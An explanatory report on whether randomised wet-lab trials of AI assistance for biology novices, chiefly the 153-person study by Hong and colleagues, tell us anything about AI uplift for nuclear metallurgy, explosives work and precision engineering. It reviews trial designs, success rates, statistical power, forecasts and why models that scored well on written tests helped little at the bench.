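# Do Wet-Lab Findings on AI Assistance Apply to Nuclear Fabrication Skills?

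## What is being compared, and why does the evidence come from biology?

Large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, can explain a technical procedure step by step, answer questions about it and comment on a photograph of the result. AI developers and governments worry that this help could let people who mean harm do technical work they could not do before. Much of that work is manual, and a correct written answer does not show that a beginner could carry it out. A few research groups have therefore put beginners in laboratories, given some a model and others only the internet, and compared how many in each group succeeded. Nearly all the public trials of this kind are in biology.

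Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) ran the largest of these studies, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. Over eight weeks, 153 people with minimal laboratory experience worked on tasks that model building a virus from its genetic sequence. Of those with AI models, 5.2% finished the core tasks, against 6.6% of those without. The inference at issue is that if AI gave beginners only limited help in biology studies like this one, it should also give them only limited help with the hands-on work of making nuclear weapon parts.

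One of the trial's co-authors gives the inference some support. In a post for METR (2026), a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI models, the co-author wrote that the trial directly addressed a single case, a novice attempting laboratory tasks, but considered it useful evidence about many others. This was because models' scores on benchmarks (fixed sets of questions or computer tasks) seem to be highly correlated across fields. A model that does well on virology questions probably does well on metallurgy questions too, but it doesn't follow that a beginner who can use advice about growing cells can use advice about working metal.

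Others expect AI to matter more in the nuclear case. Allison and Herzog (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation*, argue that AI may lower the know-how barriers in nuclear design and fabrication, and that models trained on open scientific literature and technical manuals may guide less experienced staff through the work. They wrote before Hong and colleagues published and note that little systematic research exists on the question, so they are projecting from the general pace of AI progress, not from observations of people learning a craft. One can also argue that AI would help less than in biology, because governments keep much of the nuclear record secret and models therefore have less text to learn from.

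Which of these is right depends less on the trial's main result than on why the beginners failed. If they failed because manual skill cannot be learned from text, the finding should hold for any craft. If they failed because the models made mistakes specific to genetics, one could infer little from the trial about a machine shop.

### The terms

*Uplift* is how much better a person performs a task with an AI model than without it. The comparison group usually has only the internet. Anthropic, which develops Claude, explains in *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) that a test of a model's usefulness should compare it with the most easily accessible alternative, which is now a web search.

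Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues (2025), who ran a ten-person pilot at Los Alamos National Laboratory in the United States, concede in *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* that uplift has no good definition. They use "real uplift" to mean that an AI system brings an untrained person to the point of competently performing a complex technical task. That definition sets a threshold, whereas the ordinary usage describes a difference. Someone whose chance of success rises from 1% to 3% has had a threefold uplift in the ordinary sense but still fails nearly every time, so two people can agree on a trial's results and still disagree about whether it found uplift. This report uses the ordinary sense from here on.

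A *wet lab* is a laboratory where people handle liquids, cells and chemicals rather than work on a computer. AI assistance that helps people with computer tasks does not necessarily help them in the wet lab. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), which tested people only on computer tasks, reports that access to models raised novices' accuracy from about 5% to over 17%, a much clearer gain than any wet-lab trial has found.

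*Explicit knowledge* is knowledge that people can put into words, numbers or drawings, such as the volume of liquid that a procedure calls for. *Tacit knowledge* is skill or know-how that people have not written down, and perhaps cannot. Anthropic uses the term for both skills that are hard to put into words, such as recognising the subtle visual cues that go with the timing of a reaction, and received wisdom, such as the parts of a protocol that nobody bothered to write out. Received wisdom may well have appeared in a forum post or a textbook footnote, and a language model trained on that text can repeat it to a beginner. People learn the hard-to-describe skills mostly through practice or by working beside someone who has them. Whether tacit knowledge will stop AI from teaching a craft therefore depends on how much of that knowledge is hard to put into words, which nobody has measured for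 most crafts.

*End-to-end success* means completing every step of a task sequence, as opposed to getting further along it. Hong and colleagues used it as their main outcome, so a participant had to grow cells, assemble a piece of DNA and produce a virus, all three, to count as a success. This measure is strict because failures compound. Suppose a sequence has three independent steps and a beginner has a 50% chance at each. The chance of completing all three is 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5, or 12.5%. Help that raises the chance at each step to 60% raises the overall chance to 21.6%, a larger proportional gain than at any single step. But if one step stays at 5%, help with the other two cannot raise the overall chance above 5%. A trial can therefore show that a model helps at most steps and still show no difference in end-to-end success. Anyone applying that result to another field needs to know whether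 the field has a step that stays this hard even with a model's help.

### The three nuclear crafts

The phrase *nuclear fabrication skills* covers three kinds of hands-on work. It excludes designing a weapon, which is mostly calculation, and acquiring the nuclear material, which many specialists consider the main obstacle.

Nuclear metallurgy is the shaping and finishing of uranium and plutonium. People who work these metals draw on general knowledge from the metal trades, but both are radioactive and react chemically with their surroundings. Plutonium is very dangerous to inhale, so workers handle it through gloves inside sealed enclosures, and rules require them to account for the material. Very few people have ever done this work, and nearly all learned it inside a government programme or a licensed company.

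Explosives work is the making, handling and checking of parts made of conventional high explosive, which nuclear weapons contain in addition to their nuclear material. Similar work is done in mining, demolition and the munitions industry, where people learn under supervision because explosives are dangerous.

Precision engineering means machining parts to within very small tolerances of the drawing, then measuring them to confirm this. It is by far the most ordinary of the three crafts. Makers of aircraft engines and optical instruments depend on it, and technical colleges teach it openly. New equipment has also changed it more than the other two. Allison and Herzog count computer-controlled machining and 3D printing among the technologies that make proliferation easier, and both move part of the skill from the worker's hands into software.

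Described in general terms, nuclear fabrication crafts resemble laboratory biology. Hong and colleagues list manual dexterity, the operation of specialised equipment, sterile technique and long procedures spread over several days among the demands of their tasks. Apart from sterile technique, the same list could describe work in a metal shop. The inference from biology to fabrication is plausible only because of this resemblance. But the resemblance is between general descriptions, and the crafts differ from each other as well as from biology, so a finding that transfers to precision engineering may not transfer to plutonium work.

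### Why the trials are in biology

The simplest reason the evidence comes from biology is that the materials are easier to get. Romero-Severson and colleagues at Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the first atomic bombs, write that biological threats can come from commonly available equipment and reagents within reach of people with modest resources, and that the starting substances occur in nature. Nuclear threats depend on fissile material, the kinds of uranium or plutonium that can sustain an explosive chain reaction, which international non-proliferation measures control. They conclude that in biology skill is one of the main barriers between a novice and a weapon, so a trial of skill in biology tests one of those barriers. Anthropic similarly notes that DNA synthesis keeps getting cheaper, suppliers sell standardised reagent kits, and standard molecular biology equipment is easy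 to get.

Biologists also have *surrogate tasks*, which are safe tasks that demand similar skills to dangerous ones. The Los Alamos volunteers put a gene for proinsulin, the precursor of insulin, into *E. coli*, a common laboratory bacterium. Participants in the trial by Hong and colleagues produced an adeno-associated virus, which biologists use to carry genes into cells and which is not known to cause disease. Romero-Severson and colleagues rank safety first among the properties of a good trial task. They require that the task use no hazardous materials and that no probable mistake by a participant create any. The proinsulin task meets that standard, but work with uranium, plutonium or high explosives does not. Among the nuclear crafts, only precision engineering, practised on ordinary metal, comes close to meeting it.

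Anthropic and OpenAI also give biological risks priority over nuclear ones. Of the four categories of catastrophic risk in Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), two concern chemical and biological weapons and none concerns nuclear weapons. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), which the company uses to decide which capabilities need safeguards, includes biological and chemical capabilities among its three "tracked" categories. It places nuclear and radiological capabilities among its research categories, which did not yet meet the criteria for tracking. Anthropic explains its focus on biology by the severity of the possible harm, since a virus can spread far beyond its first target, and by falling material barriers. Governments partly share this priority. For example, the US government's AI Action Plan (2025) includes biosecurity measures such as better screening of orders for synthetic DNA.

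The contrast is easy to overstate, because OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which sets out how the company meets its obligations under Californian and European law, covers nuclear and radiological risks as well as chemical and biological ones. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reported in August that the company was revising the Preparedness Framework, so the 2025 categories may change. Still, funding follows priority, and these trials take money and a lot of staff time. According to METR, the trial by Hong and colleagues cost $1.9 million and took a team of four more than a year. Anthropic said in September 2025 that it was co-sponsoring a larger wet-lab study through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers. No comparable sponsor has announced a trial of nuclear fabrication skills.

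Secrecy would also make a trial of nuclear fabrication skills hard to run. The organisers would have to know what a correct result looks like and how to judge an attempt, and they would have to be able to publish what they find, but governments classify much of the information they would need. Anthropic wrote in August 2025 that the sensitivity of nuclear weapons information makes nuclear risks hard for a private company to evaluate alone, and that it had therefore worked with the National Nuclear Security Administration, the US agency responsible for the country's nuclear weapons. Lackner and Kara (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Security Governance*, observe that the AI community has discussed nuclear weapons less than biological ones, and suggest that the need for nuclear expertise and classified information may be the cause.

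Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI and Nuclear Security* (2026) describes a series of workshops in 2025 where AI developers and nuclear specialists discussed the theft of nuclear material and the sabotage of nuclear facilities. They limited themselves to these topics, leaving out fabrication, because people can discuss them without access to weapons information. Somebody may have tested fabrication skills in secret, but the results would probably stay secret too. The public evidence therefore comes from biology by default, and the lack of public nuclear results does not show that anyone looked and found nothing.

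### Three differences that matter to a learner

Cheap materials, harmless organisms and an open literature made the biology trials possible. They also make it comparatively easy for beginners to learn by trying, which affects what the trials can show. Three comparisons show how far the same is true of nuclear fabrication.

*Feedback speed* is how soon after an action the learner finds out whether it was right. In the Los Alamos pilot, the first two days generally ended with an overnight incubation, and volunteers could tell the next morning whether the day's work had succeeded by checking for growth. A learner who finds out within a day can still remember what he did and change it. If the result takes weeks, any of the many actions taken in the meantime might be to blame, and there is time for fewer rounds of correction. The delay also makes it harder for any coach to help, including a model,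 which has only the learner's own account to go on, and that account gets less reliable with time.

*Error cost* is what a failed attempt uses up or destroys, including materials, equipment, time and people's health. Hong and colleagues could allow participants unlimited attempts at each task within the eight weeks because a failure wasted only some reagents and some days. Unlimited attempts aren't feasible where each one consumes scarce material or may injure someone. It isn't obvious whether a higher error cost raises or lowers uplift. Beginners who can retry with little loss will teach themselves a good deal, so advice adds less. Beginners who get only one or two attempts gain more from good advice before the first, but they also lose more by following bad advice, and they may be unable to tell which they have been given.

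*Observability* is how well a learner, or a model shown a photograph or a reading, can detect a fault and trace its cause. In the trial by Hong and colleagues, about 60% of the participants with models uploaded images for analysis, which can help only if the fault shows in the image. Even the simple Los Alamos task had a result that the volunteers could not see. Growth on a plate showed that the bacteria had taken up the new DNA, but checking whether they had made proinsulin took a mass spectrometer, an instrument that identifies molecules by their mass. It did not confirm proinsulin for two of the seven people who completed all three days, and no photograph of their work would have shown a model that anything was wrong.

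## What did the laboratory trials find?

Hong and colleagues published their trial in February 2026 and cited only three earlier studies of hands-on laboratory work: one by Anthropic, the Los Alamos pilot by Romero-Severson and colleagues, and the work behind the UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*. They describe these studies as very small (ten people or fewer), short, or both.

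### How the largest trial worked

The 153 participants came from the Boston area, and 81% were undergraduates. The organisers accepted only people with two weeks or less of hands-on experience in the main techniques. Half came from the biological sciences, so many knew some biology but had little practice in these techniques. They received hourly pay and a bonus for completing the study.

An independent statistician's program randomly assigned 77 of them to work with AI models and the internet, and 76 to work with the internet alone. Random assignment makes it unlikely that one group was much more able than the other at the start, so the models are the most likely cause of any large difference at the end. Everyone took a four-hour course in using language models before learning which group they were in.

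The group with models could use anything that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI offered, starting in June 2025 with models such as Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5 and o3. GPT-5 became available only two weeks before the trial ended. The models ran without safety classifiers, the filters that developers add to block dangerous questions. The other group could search the web, watch videos and read journals and forums, but network controls blocked all known AI tools. Four of the 76 people in this group admitted to using AI occasionally, but excluding them did not change any conclusion.

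The laboratory work ran for 39 four-hour sessions, or 156 hours in all. It began with a warm-up task, micropipetting (accurately measuring very small volumes of liquid). Three core tasks followed: cell culture (keeping human cells alive and multiplying), molecular cloning (assembling pieces of DNA) and virus production. A fifth task, RNA quantification (measuring how much of a particular RNA molecule a sample contained), opened only at the 23rd session.

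The staff who assessed the results did not know who had used AI. Two coordinators with no part in the assessment collected the samples, and the team mixed the two groups' samples together before testing them. Success depended mainly on comparing instrument readings with fixed thresholds, which left little room for opinion. The participants knew which group they were in, and people who think they are in the worse group may try less hard, but both groups reported similar levels of effort and frustration in questionnaires.

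Hong and colleagues registered their main outcome before the trial began, and their analysis plan before they learned who had been in which group. On the second day, though, they eased the entry standard for the later tasks because few people were passing the warm-up. After the trial, but before learning the group assignments, they lowered the threshold for virus production because they had given participants too little material to reach the original one. Both changes applied equally to the two groups.

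The Frontier Model Forum and two philanthropic funders paid for the study, and staff from several AI companies helped design it. Hong and colleagues write that the funders had no authority over its design or conduct. Industry funding is a reason to be suspicious of a finding of little uplift, but the researchers registered the outcome measure in advance and the assessors didn't know which group each participant was in, which limits how far anyone could have steered the result.

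### What the organisers supplied and left out

The organisers supplied much of what a beginner working alone would have to find. Participants had a fully equipped laboratory, safety training, a stock of reagents, the starting materials for each task and a sequencing service that returned results within a day. They also had the advantage of unlimited attempts. But they got no protocols or equipment lessons, and they had to pick the right reagents from an inventory that included irrelevant ones.

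The tasks were also largely independent. The organisers provided the DNA for virus production, so a participant who failed at cloning could still produce a virus. End-to-end success in this trial therefore means passing three separate tests, which is easier than completing one continuous project. The cloning task was simpler than real cloning, and participants did not have to buy materials or set up a laboratory. Hong and colleagues warn against concluding that their participants could have established a working laboratory or completed a whole project unaided.

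Other rules made the trial harder than real life. Participants had only eight weeks, worked alone, could not ask a person for help and could not study the tasks outside their sessions. Someone with a serious purpose would not face these limits. The success rates are therefore a poor guide to what a beginner could manage elsewhere, since some of the trial's conditions raised them and others lowered them by unknown amounts. The comparison between the groups is more reliable because both worked under the same conditions, but it covers only the kinds of help that the tasks allowed for. If models are especially good at advising people on what to buy or how to equip a room, this trial could not have detected it.

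### Success at the tasks

Four of the 77 people with AI models completed all three core tasks, as did five of the 76 without. The risk ratio, which is the success rate with AI divided by the rate without it, was 0.79. Its 95% confidence interval, the range of true values that fit the data reasonably well, ran from 0.24 to 2.62. Models could therefore have cut a beginner's chances by about three quarters or more than doubled them, so the main result rules out a very large benefit but little else.

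The individual tasks are more informative because more people completed them. In the table below, the percentages for the five tasks come from *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, a summary by Active Site, the research nonprofit that ran the trial. The other figures come from Hong and colleagues.

| Task | With models | Internet only | Risk ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
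| Micropipetting | 82% | 78% | 1.05 (0.89–1.25) |
| Cell culture | 69% | 55% | 1.25 (0.97–1.62) |
| Molecular cloning | 16% | 18% | 0.85 (0.42–1.69) |
| Virus production | 18% | 12% | 1.54 (0.72–3.29) |
| RNA quantification | 10% | 7% | 1.58 (0.57–4.43) |
| All three core tasks | 5.2% | 6.6% | 0.79 (0.24–2.62) |

The group with models did better at four of the five tasks, but every interval includes 1, the value for no difference.

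Cell culture gives the best evidence that models helped, with success rates of 68.8% with models and 55.3% without. Hong and colleagues put the probability of a gap at least that large, if models made no difference, at 5.9%, just above the conventional cut-off of 5%. This analysis includes 25 people who dropped out or missed too many sessions. Among the 128 who attended nearly all sessions, 64 in each group, 79.7% succeeded with models and 62.5% without. In this per-protocol analysis, the probability was 2.5%.

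The per-protocol figure needs some care because selecting people by attendance partly undoes the random assignment, although the groups lost almost the same number of people. Hong and colleagues also did not adjust for testing several tasks, reasoning that each one measures a distinct skill. Dividing the 5% cut-off among the five tasks would set a threshold of 1%, which the result does not meet. Other measures also favored the group with models, though. People with models succeeded at cell culture about six days earlier on average, and their median number of attempts was three, against four for people without models.

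More than half of the people without AI succeeded at cell culture using only the internet and repeated attempts. This was the task that many people expected to depend on tacit knowledge, because laboratory workers usually learn sterile technique and the look of healthy cells from a mentor. Whatever tacit knowledge the task requires, many beginners could acquire it within eight weeks without a teacher.

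The gains on other tasks did not show in the main outcome because of cloning. By the percentages in the table, 14 people with models produced virus, compared with nine without. But only four of those 14 had also completed the other core tasks, compared with five of the nine. Twelve people with models completed cloning, compared with 14 without, partly because the models often recommended the wrong DNA sequences and reagents.

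Success also seems to have been concentrated in a few people. Participants had to succeed at cell culture before they could attempt virus production. If success at cloning had been unrelated to success at the other two tasks, between 2% and 3% of each group would have finished all three core tasks. The actual figures were about twice that or more, presumably because some people were good at all the tasks. In line with this, scores on a non-verbal reasoning test predicted success at cell culture. Each additional standard deviation nearly doubled the odds, while earlier biology experience made no visible difference. With so few finishers, the main outcome depended heavily on how many such people each group happened to contain. Active Site similarly says that one or two lucky participants could swing the result.

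### Partial progress and the pooled estimate

Because so few people finished, Hong and colleagues also looked at how far everyone got. They divided the four tasks after the warm-up into 22 steps and counted how many people in each group completed each step. The group with models was ahead at 21 of them, all but the final step of cloning. In its summary, Active Site divides the work differently and reports that group ahead at 16 of 17 steps.

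This is weaker evidence than it sounds because the 21 steps are not independent. Anyone who reaches the fifth step of a task has already completed the first four, so a group that starts well tends to stay ahead. Hong and colleagues accounted for this with a statistical model that treats each person's furthest step as a single outcome. It gives a probability of between 81% and 96%, depending on the task, that AI helped people get further.

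They argue that such progress matters even without final success, because people who reach later steps may be more likely to finish eventually. That is plausible, but the trial did not follow anyone past the eighth week. The cloning results suggest a reason for doubt, since the group with models led until the last step and then fell behind. A beginner who completes most of a task but cannot finish it has no usable product.

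Hong and colleagues also combined the results of all five tasks, allowing for the difficulty of each task and the ability of each person. They estimated that models multiply the chance of success at a typical task of this kind by 1.42. Given the data and the assumptions of their statistical model, there is a 95% probability that the true ratio is between 0.74 and 2.62 (the 95% credible interval), and an 85.5% probability that it is above 1, meaning that models help at all.

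If 10% of beginners could complete a task with the internet alone, about 14% could complete it with the internet and AI models. Hong and colleagues did not plan this analysis before the trial, and they present it as supplementary. It is still the best single summary of the evidence because it uses all of the data instead of only nine successes. The estimate is for tasks like these five, and it can't be used to determine whether a task in a metal shop would be "typical" in the same sense.

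### What the trial could have missed

When planning their trial, Hong and colleagues assumed that 18.8% of people would finish the core tasks with the internet alone and 40.4% with models. At those rates, about 75 people in each group would have given the trial 90% statistical power, meaning a 90% chance of detecting the difference.

Only 6.6% of the internet group finished. Hong and colleagues calculate that, at this rate, the trial had 36% power to detect a doubling of the odds of success, which would raise the share of finishers to about 12%. It had 73% power to detect a tripling, which would raise the share to about 17%. So if models had doubled the odds, a trial of this size would probably have missed it.

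The trial supports saying that AI gave no large uplift for these tasks and these models, but not that it gave no uplift, because it could not distinguish no uplift from a moderate amount. An inference about nuclear work that starts from "no uplift" therefore rests on a claim the trial did not establish.

### The Los Alamos pilot

Romero-Severson and colleagues drew their ten volunteers from Los Alamos employees with no laboratory experience. They randomly assigned five to use the internet and ChatGPT o1, an OpenAI model, and the other five to use the internet alone. The proinsulin task took three days.

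On the first attempt, three of the five people with the model completed all three days, compared with one of the five without it. After a second attempt, the totals rose to four with the model and three without. Mass spectrometry confirmed the product for three of those four and two of those three.

These differences could easily have arisen by chance. If the model made no difference, a first-attempt gap of at least three to one in its favour would still occur about one time in four. Romero-Severson and colleagues accept that the study was too small to support a statistical conclusion. They describe the results as consistent with uplift and argue that studies like theirs should aim to observe how people use a model.

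On the first attempt, nine of the ten people passed the first day, but only four of those nine passed the second. Everyone who reached the third day passed it. As with cloning in the larger trial, one stage accounted for most of the failures, so a model would have had to help with that stage to change the outcome much. Three of the five people with the model passed the second day on the first attempt, compared with one of the four without it. Apart from one person who had already failed on the first day, this accounts for the whole difference in first-attempt success.

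When volunteers in either group got stuck, a specialist offered help, such as suggesting how to word another question to the model, and gave brief guidance before a second attempt. This may have narrowed the gap between the groups, since people without a model had no other source of tailored advice. The second-attempt figures therefore describe beginners who had some human coaching. Romero-Severson and colleagues say that the task separated the groups poorly, because most people without AI could complete it, and that the help they gave makes even this uncertain.

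The pilot is weak evidence on its own, but as in the larger trial's cell culture task, people with models tended to succeed in fewer attempts, and the gap was smaller after further tries. That would matter where attempts are scarce, but neither study tested it directly, and the evidence comes from only one task in each.

### The UK AI Security Institute's unpublished studies

The most optimistic public statement about AI help in the lab comes from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models. It reported in December 2025 that beginners in its internal studies completed difficult wet-lab tasks with the help of a language model, and that those who used the model more during the experiment were more likely to succeed. The Institute presents this as evidence that models that answer troubleshooting questions well also help people in practice.

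The Institute published almost nothing else about these studies. The report does not give the number of people, the tasks, the models, the success rates or the length of the work. It also mentions no comparison group. Without one, the statement cannot establish uplift, because some beginners will succeed at hard tasks whatever help they have. More than half of Hong and colleagues' internet group succeeded at cell culture. The Institute did publish a figure for a written task. Non-experts who used models had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol for recovering a virus, compared with people who had only the internet. The Institute says it aims to release more of its laboratory results.

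The Institute's link between heavier use and success doesn't show that use caused the success, because people who are making progress have more to ask about and people who have given up ask nothing. Hong and colleagues looked for the same link in cell culture and found no clear one. Heavier users did somewhat better, with an odds ratio of 1.39, but the interval runs from 0.71 to 2.73. The number of images people uploaded made no difference. The two findings do not strictly contradict each other, because the interval is wide enough to allow for a real effect and the Institute's tasks may have been quite different. Hong and colleagues' result deserves more weight because they published their numbers and the Institute did not.

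### How the results compared with forecasts

Before the results of the larger trial were in, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 30 superforecasters (people with a record of accurate forecasts), 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists to predict its outcome. Parry, Williams and colleagues report the answers in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*. The median forecast was that 12% of people would complete the core tasks with the internet alone and 27% would with models. The internet-only forecast was nearly twice the rate that the trial found, and the forecast for models was about five times the rate found.

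The superforecasters came closest, with median forecasts of 8% and 16%. The biosecurity experts came next, and the virologists, who know the work best, were furthest off, at 30% and 40%. Parry and colleagues caution that the groups were small. None of the differences between groups was statistically significant, although the order of the groups held in more than three quarters of the resampled datasets.

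The forecasters clearly overestimated how many beginners would succeed with models. They predicted 27%, but four successes out of 77 are compatible with a true rate of roughly 2% to 13%. The trial provides weaker evidence against their prediction that models would somewhat more than double the success rate, because the interval for the ratio extends to 2.62. The virologists expected a much smaller proportional gain, from 30% to 40%. That is a ratio of about 1.3, near the pooled estimate of 1.42, so they may have been the most accurate about how much models would help, even though they overestimated the beginners most. This comparison is rough because it divides one median by another.

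When planning the trial, the organisers assumed that 53% of people without models would succeed at cell culture, and 55% did. They assumed 58.5% would succeed at cloning and 42% at virus production, but only 18% and 12% did. Although they understood the work well enough to design the trial, they overestimated success at cloning and virus production more than threefold. This is a reason to be wary of specialists' confident estimates of what beginners could do in metallurgy or machining, where nobody has published a trial to check them against.

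Parry and colleagues then asked how the results changed people's views of biological risk. Before the trial, the median respondent estimated a 0.3% chance that a human-caused disease outbreak in 2028 would kill at least 100,000 people or do at least $1 trillion of damage. Of the 65 people who answered again after seeing the results, 26 lowered their estimate, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it. The median fell to 0.2%. Although the results had surprised them, most respondents treated the trial as weak evidence about the overall danger.

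They also predicted the results of repeating the trial with newer models. The median forecast was that 7% of people with models would finish the core tasks in 2026, and 11% in 2030. Asked to suppose instead that a repeat found five times as many successes with models as without, they raised their median estimate of outbreak risk from 0.3% to 0.7%. The forecasts of 7% and 11% imply slow improvement in bench results, but Parry and colleagues note that models' benchmark scores have so far risen faster than most forecasters expected.

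### Evidence from newer models

Developers have since replaced the models behind all of these results several times, but new laboratory evidence has come more slowly. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*, a review from September 2026, still relies mainly on the trial from the summer of 2025 for evidence on beginners doing laboratory tasks.

Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, reexamined that trial's transcripts and found that the models had often given wrong advice and that a 2026 model gives better advice. If bad advice was what stopped people at cloning, repeating the trial with a 2026 model could produce quite different results. But the reanalysis compared only the quality of advice, so it cannot show how many more beginners would succeed in the laboratory. Active Site says it intends to repeat the trial as models and their users change.

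## Why did models that beat experts on paper help novices so little at the bench?

When the laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues began in June 2025, the best models already outscored specialists on written questions about laboratory work. According to METR, OpenAI's o3, one of the models in the trial, outscored 94% of expert virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of troubleshooting questions, even though the experts were answering in their own specialities. In the trial, beginners with access to o3 and competing models did only modestly better than beginners without them.

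### How large the gap is

*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, by Zhang, Knight and colleagues, is the closest comparison because it also recruited beginners and gave them some of the same models. Ten people with no scientific background answered written questions over two months, alternating between using models and using the internet alone. Another 47 people, who had scientific training and could program, mostly did one computer task each, either with models or with the internet alone. Participants had up to 13 hours for the longest tasks.

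Novices with models were about three and a half times as accurate as novices without them. Zhang and colleagues report this as 4.16 times as accurate, with an interval from 2.63 to 6.87, but that figure is a ratio of odds, where odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. On three of the four question sets with expert scores, novices with models also beat experts who had only the internet. On the Virology Capabilities Test, for example, they scored 0.277 against the experts' 0.222, although the experts had no more than 30 minutes per question.

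The UK AI Security Institute reports a similar figure for non-experts writing virus protocols, who had 4.7 times the odds of producing a feasible one with AI (interval 2.8 to 7.9). The Institute scores AI-written protocols out of ten, and a score below five means that at least one essential part is missing. It tested some of the protocols in a laboratory to check the scores. On its biology troubleshooting questions, human experts scored 44% and the best models scored a little over 80%.

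The bench gains look smaller even on the same scale. Cell culture, the task with the largest absolute gain in the trial, has an odds ratio of about 1.8, calculated from the counts that Hong and colleagues report, with a rough 95% interval of 0.9 to 3.5. Both on-paper figures are above that interval. The other tasks have lower estimates, but they had so few successes that their intervals are too wide to rule out a larger effect. The tasks and participants differed between the studies, so the comparison is approximate, but the gap is probably real.

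### On paper, the model can do the task itself

A novice using a model on a written test can hand in the model's answer. Zhang and colleagues found that answers from people with models were longer and more often written as numbered steps, and they concluded that many contained text the model had written. About 80% of these people got direct answers to key questions. A written test of a novice with a model therefore largely tests the model, while at the bench the novice still has to do the work by hand.

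Novices using models often did worse than the models did alone. On a set of molecular biology questions, novices with models scored 0.253, while the best model alone scored 0.492. On LAB-Bench, a test of practical research skills, novices with models scored 0.422 and the best model 0.605. The clearest exception was Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard questions, where novices with models scored 0.278 and the best model 0.211. That result calls for caution because a few participants found some of the questions posted in full online, and the researchers stopped collecting data for it early.

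Models also seem to have helped on paper by correcting mistakes. The researchers estimate that access to models added 37 percentage points to the share of answers in which a major error was corrected, although the interval runs from about 6 to 67 and a language model did the classifying. A mistake in written work is in the text the model is given, but a mistake in a dish of cells reaches the model only if the novice notices something wrong and describes it.

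Models gave novices no advantage on one written task, a long virology design problem. Novices with models scored 0.534 and those without scored 0.582. Everyone had received the published paper that describes the underlying method, and Zhang and colleagues suspect that this made the task a test of reading rather than of finding information. They also accidentally left out part of the instructions, which weakens the result. If they are right, much of the models' advantage on written tasks comes from finding the right document, and a beginner in a laboratory who has that document still has most of the work to do.

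### Judging advice and asking for it

Hong and colleagues suggest that novices lack the background to recognise a wrong or incomplete answer, or to know what to ask next. Their best evidence comes from the cloning task, where participants had to choose DNA fragments and reagents before they could start. Participants with models submitted their first request for materials sooner than the internet group, but requested the correct materials at about the same rate.

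Between weeks two and eight of the trial, people with models came to think the models helped them less, while people without models became more convinced that models would have helped. Both groups reported similar effort and frustration, so the decline among people with models probably reflects their experience with the advice and not just tiredness with the work.

In the study by Zhang and colleagues, 83% of beginners with models made some attempt to verify the output, and about half expressed uncertainty when comparing answers from different models. Even so, when they said they were 100% confident, they were right about 45% of the time, compared with about 35% for people without models. They also did better when they deferred more to the models, which suggests that some of them were rejecting good advice.

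Trusting the models more works for novices on a written test, where the model is usually better than they are, but it would have done harm in the cloning task, where the models were often wrong. A novice who cannot tell which situation he is in has no good rule to follow. This problem is harder to fix by training people to use AI, because they lack knowledge of the subject.

Knowing what to ask is a separate difficulty. The trial's co-author, writing for METR, points out that a trial like this measures the most a model can do combined with the participants' skill at drawing it out. Many people may be slow to learn to use a new model well, and other developers may need months to build useful tools on top of it. On this view, the trial understates what the same models could do for a more practised user.

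The uneven use of the models gives some support to this. People sent an average of 23 prompts a day, about one every ten minutes of a session, but total use over the eight weeks ranged from almost nothing to 1.4 million tokens (the fragments of text that models process). However, people who reported more prior experience with language models did no better at cell culture. Among people given models, each additional standard deviation of experience was associated with an odds ratio of 0.78, with an interval of 0.46 to 1.31, which includes no effect. But experience was self-reported, and cell culture may be a poor test because the models explained it well to almost anyone who asked.

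Evidence from the UK AI Security Institute suggests that clumsy wording is not the whole problem. The institute wrote its image-based troubleshooting questions to imitate how a novice would ask for help, and in mid-2025 models beat experts on them for the first time. But whoever wrote those questions understood the fault and chose a photograph that showed it, which a real novice would also have to do.

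### Images and equipment

There is only thin evidence that novices gained little because they shared too few images with the models, though a photograph can show a model things that a beginner has no words for. Hong and colleagues report that 40% of the people with models never uploaded an image. The true share may well be lower, because the count leaves out images sent to Claude, which the researchers could not export, and Claude accounted for about a quarter of all the text generated. People who sent more images did no better at cell culture, although the interval for the odds ratio, from 0.59 to 1.52, leaves room for an effect either way. The co-author writing for METR also thinks it will take more data to know whether images help.

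According to the Institute, until shortly before the trial models gave far worse advice on laboratory photographs than a PhD student in a relevant laboratory could. Participants who tried a photograph early and got a poor answer had little reason to keep trying.

Romero-Severson and colleagues saw a different kind of error, involving equipment, while designing their pilot at Los Alamos. Volunteers used a version of ChatGPT that worked with video and sound as well as text, and it frequently told them to press a red button on machines that had none. Without a clear view of a machine or its manual, a general model can fill in details that are plausible for laboratory equipment but wrong for that machine. An experienced technician would ignore the instruction, but a beginner may spend time looking for the button.

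The researchers gave no count of these errors, and the problem seemed to go away when they switched to ChatGPT o1 with its "deep research" mode, which searches the web before answering. The errors therefore illustrate how a model can fail a novice, but they do not explain the results of the reported pilot. They do not explain the larger trial's results either, since Hong and colleagues do not list invented equipment features among the problems they saw. The Los Alamos volunteers complained instead that o1's answers were so detailed that reading them slowed the work. They had also found the video and sound version distracting and mostly went back to written instructions, so a richer interface does not necessarily suit people whose hands are busy.

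### Learning from video

Both groups in the trial named YouTube as the most helpful resource, ahead of any single model. Hong and colleagues think watching someone may teach sterile technique, or what healthy cells look like, better than exchanging text. This is plausible, but the ranking compares YouTube with each model separately. Participants with models spent more time with them than with any single website, but divided that time among ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, so the models together might have ranked higher.

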